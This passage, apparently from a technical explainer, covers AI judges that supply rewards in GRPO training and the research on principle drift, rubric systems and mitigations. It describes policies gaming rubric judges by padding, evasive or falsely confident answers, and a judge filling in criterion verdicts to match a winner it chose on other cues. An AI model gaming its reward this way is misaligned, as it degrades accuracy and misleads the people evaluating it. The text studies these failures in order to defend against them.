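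During training, all the answers come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own model would apply equally to each and cancel out in GRPO. A preference for familiar phrasing would not cancel, since some answers resemble the judge's writing more than others, and the policy would gradually move towards that style. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote an answer probably wouldn't help much, because the answers are unlabeled and the judge may favor one only because it seems to read well. A principle has to name the features themselves, such as a habit of ending every answer with a summary.

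An answer that doesn't win can still influence which of the others does, because a language model reads all the answers in one prompt and its processing of each can depend on the rest. This can be useful, as when a third answer that mentions an exchange shows the judge what a bare refusal leaves out. It is a bias if a clumsy third answer makes a similar but mediocre one look good.

A fair test of whether a third answer affects the choice between A and B has to control for position, so it should use all six orders of the three answers, with A before B in half of them. If A beats B in 60% of judgements on the pair alone, shown in both orders, and the third answer has no effect, then A should also get about 60% of the picks that go to either A or B across the six orders. A clear departure from 60% shows that the third answer matters, and a person can then read the judge's reasoning to see whether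 that answer exposed a real fault in A or B. Running the same test with and without an instruction to judge each answer on its merits would show whether a principle reduces the effect.

One answer in a list may make another look better, but a policy trained by GRPO has little chance to exploit this. The answer that helps another win gets a losing answer's reward, so training discourages it. The risk is greater for a developer comparing finished models, because adding a weak model to the lists could change which of two strong models ranks higher.

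### Criteria that bend to the answers

Principle drift is easier to exploit. It happens when a judge reads an answer before writing the criteria for it, and so tends to write criteria that the answer meets. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, describes how policies learn to exploit this during training by writing flashy or evasive answers.

For example, a user might ask whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old washing machine with a broken pump. One answer says the decision depends on many personal factors and recommends neither option. A judge that reads this answer before writing its criteria may write that a good answer "respects the complexity of the decision" and give it a high score. If the judge had written its criteria from the question alone, it would probably have asked for a recommendation, or at least for the repair price above which replacing the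 machine makes more sense, and the evasive answer would have failed.

The remedy is to have the judge write its criteria after reading only the question, and to score the answers by those criteria in a second step. The researchers' model for this, IP-GRM, has 16 billion parameters and was trained on about 8,000 examples of criteria and judgements. They used it as the reward in GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model for creative writing. In their summary, they report that policies trained this way were more stable during training, harder to fool, and better at creative writing, safety and reasoning.

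In the notation of IP-GRM, P stands for the principles, R for the answer and Q for the question, and the method ensures that

I(P; R | Q) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The formula means that once you know the question, the criteria tell you nothing more about the answer. Keeping them separate also saves work, because the judge writes one set of criteria per prompt and reuses it for all eight answers in the GRPO group. The answers are therefore judged by the same standard, whereas a judge that wrote new criteria for each answer could give two of them the same score for different reasons.

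The formula still leaves a policy some things to exploit. The criteria depend on the question, so a policy that sees thousands of questions can learn which criteria the judge usually uses. If questions about purchases nearly always lead to a criterion about comparing costs, the policy will learn to include a cost comparison even when it isn't useful. The judge can also overlook something when it sees only the question.

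Principles that a developer writes before training can't drift in this way, but the judge can still interpret them loosely, as it did when it counted warnings about poison as safe advice about a dog. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects this kind of error. Their judges compared two answers, wrote criteria, gave a verdict on each criterion and then named a winner. The researchers compared the verdicts on each criterion and the choice of winner with references derived from people's written feedback.

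| Judge | Right winner | Right verdict on a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| After GRPO that rewards only the right winner | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| After GRPO that also supervises the criteria | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding only the final verdict made the judge better at picking winners but worse at applying its criteria. It apparently learned to choose a winner by other cues and then fill in its verdicts on the criteria to match. RewardAnything and DeepSeek-GRM also learned from rewards that didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so they could have the same weakness.

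One solution uses a second model, called a probe. The probe is given the two answers and a single criterion, but not the other criteria or the judge's final choice. It picks the better answer on that criterion or declares a tie, and training rewards the judge for agreeing with it. Without this reward, accuracy on single criteria was 56.45%, so most of the improvement came from the probe. The full method still got about a third of the single-criterion verdicts wrong.

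A developer with fixed principles can use this idea without any training. A program asks the judge for a pick under each principle separately, then applies the order of priority itself. With three principles this takes three calls per list, but the judge can no longer adjust its reading of the first principle to fit an answer it would favor for other reasons.

### Judging by the right differences

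Criteria written from the question alone may miss the difference that matters, because it may be one nobody would anticipate. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that the difference between two particular answers is often more informative than a general list of criteria. Their judge, RightDiff, reads both answers, lists their differences, and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers, and picks the winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user made a specific request about them.

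That order makes principle drift more likely, and the researchers try to prevent it in the training data. A large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, first lists the differences between the answers and quotes the words that support them, without saying which answer is better. With the answers hidden, it then writes the criteria from only the question and the list of differences. Finally, it sees the answers again and judges them by those criteria. The researchers discard examples in which the teacher's pick doesn't match the dataset's label or a quotation doesn't appear in the answer.

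After fine-tuning on 50,000 such examples, the judge trains with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that it gets right only some of the time. Its reward is

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 if the judge names the right winner and 0 otherwise. R_align compares the judge's differences and criteria with the teacher's. Each of the judge's claims can match at most one item in the reference list, and if the list has K items, only the first K claims count. With three reference items and match scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, R_align is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Adding claims beyond the first K therefore doesn't raise the score, and a vague claim that could match several items gets credit for at most one. Among verdicts that name the right winner, those based on better evidence get a higher reward, whereas R_out alone would reward them equally.

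The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. On the chat questions in these tests it scored 89.4% and 73.1%, so its accuracy fell much less than GPT-4o's when style could mislead the judge, though it was less accurate than GPT-4o on the ordinary chat questions. Chen, Huang and colleagues present it as better than leading proprietary judges, but the judges they compared it with date from 2024. The comparison also leaves out RewardAnything, which started from the same base model and scored 83.1% on RM-Bench with a principle that suited the test, though the two setups may differ.

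Only its training data protects RightDiff against drift. At run time it reads both answers before it writes any criteria, and a policy trained against it could learn to produce features that it wrongly treats as material. The researchers report that policies trained on its preferences by DPO improved without exploiting length. But DPO uses a fixed set of verdicts, so the policy has far less opportunity to find weaknesses than it would under GRPO. RightDiff also compares only two answers. With eight, a judge could list the differences between all of them at once, but nobody has shown that this training works for lists.

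### A rubric system built for reinforcement learning

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, propose a defence for the training loop itself. A meta-rubric, which resembles a constitution, states the general principles, how to weigh criteria and which failures are never acceptable. For each pair of answers, a general language model identifies the differences and writes weighted criteria under the meta-rubric. It then compares the answers on each criterion with a score v from −2 to 2, and a program combines the scores:

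s = (w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_K v_K) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K)

For the shop's assistant, the weights might be 3 for agreement with the policy, 2 for explaining the customer's options and 1 for brevity. An answer that is much better on the first, slightly better on the second and slightly worse on the third scores (6 + 2 − 1) / 6, or about 1.17. Because the program does the arithmetic, the judge can't give sensible verdicts on the criteria and then pick a winner that contradicts them.

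For each GRPO group of eight answers, the system draws one at random as an anchor and compares the other seven with it, which takes seven judgements instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Separately, programs check whatever they can verify on a single answer, such as its length, its format or the result of a calculation. Failing a check can reduce an answer's reward or disqualify it. These checks are the system's strongest protection against exploitation, because writing style can't bias a measurement such as a word count.

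Its other protection is that people can edit the meta-rubric without retraining the judge. An automated search improves the general part of the meta-rubric by adding, deleting and rewriting criteria. The model that proposes the edits receives only an overall accuracy score, not the preference data, which makes it harder to fit the rubric to individual cases. For specialised fields such as coding, people review and approve the proposed changes.

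Jia and colleagues report the best results on four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and steady gains when the system replaced a score-producing reward model in reinforcement learning. The design still lets the answers influence the criteria, so it depends on the meta-rubric to limit drift. The random anchor can also make scores within a group hard to compare. If one answer differs from the anchor mainly in accuracy and another mainly in tone, the system may judge them by different criteria, yet GRPO compares their scores as if they were on the same scale. IP-GRM avoids this by using one set of criteria for the whole group.

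### What happens when a policy trains against a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tested how policies exploit this kind of reward. One judge applied a rubric to supply the reward during training. A panel of three strong judges from different model families, not used in training, then evaluated the policy. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's don't, the policy has learned to satisfy that particular judge.

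They separate two ways this can happen. In the first, the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Weak judges did this when an answer only implied something the rubric required it to state, and when it merely touched on the right topic. A rubric for the shop, for example, might require the answer to state the 60-day limit for exchanges. "We're flexible about exchanges" is on topic, and a lenient judge might accept it. A policy that tries thousands of phrasings will find ones like this that the judge wrongly accepts. Stronger judges reduced this exploitation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

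In the second case, the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric is incomplete, so a better judge doesn't help. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. This makes sense because adding a sentence can satisfy a criterion about presence, and such a rubric doesn't penalise unnecessary sentences. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, so their preference alone wouldn't prove that the policy got worse, but the decline in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

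A judge that picks from a list has this problem too. If its principles reward thoroughness and don't mention accuracy, the most padded answer in each group wins, and the trained model will pad its next answers more. Principles that rank any answer with a false statement below those without one, as the shop's principle does for false statements about shop policy, give the judge a basis for rejecting some padded answers. But such principles only cover failures that somebody thought of, and fixing one failure can push the model towards another. A model that can no longer gain by writing more may learn to sound more certain. A developer who adds a principle against length should therefore also track confidence, flattery and errors in the model's answers.

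The researchers also propose a warning sign that requires no judge, the self-internalization gap. It uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to text, and it shows when a policy trained with a weak judge has stopped improving. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what went wrong.

A developer can look for failures that the principles don't mention by comparing a judge that has the principles with one that doesn't. Every few hundred training steps, both judges compare the current policy's answers to a sample of prompts with its answers from before training. When the judge with the principles prefers the new answer and the other judge prefers the old one, a person should read both answers. In some of these cases, the principles will be working as intended, since they exist to change the judge's default preferences. In the others, the person will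 find a failure that the principles don't mention and can write a principle to cover it.
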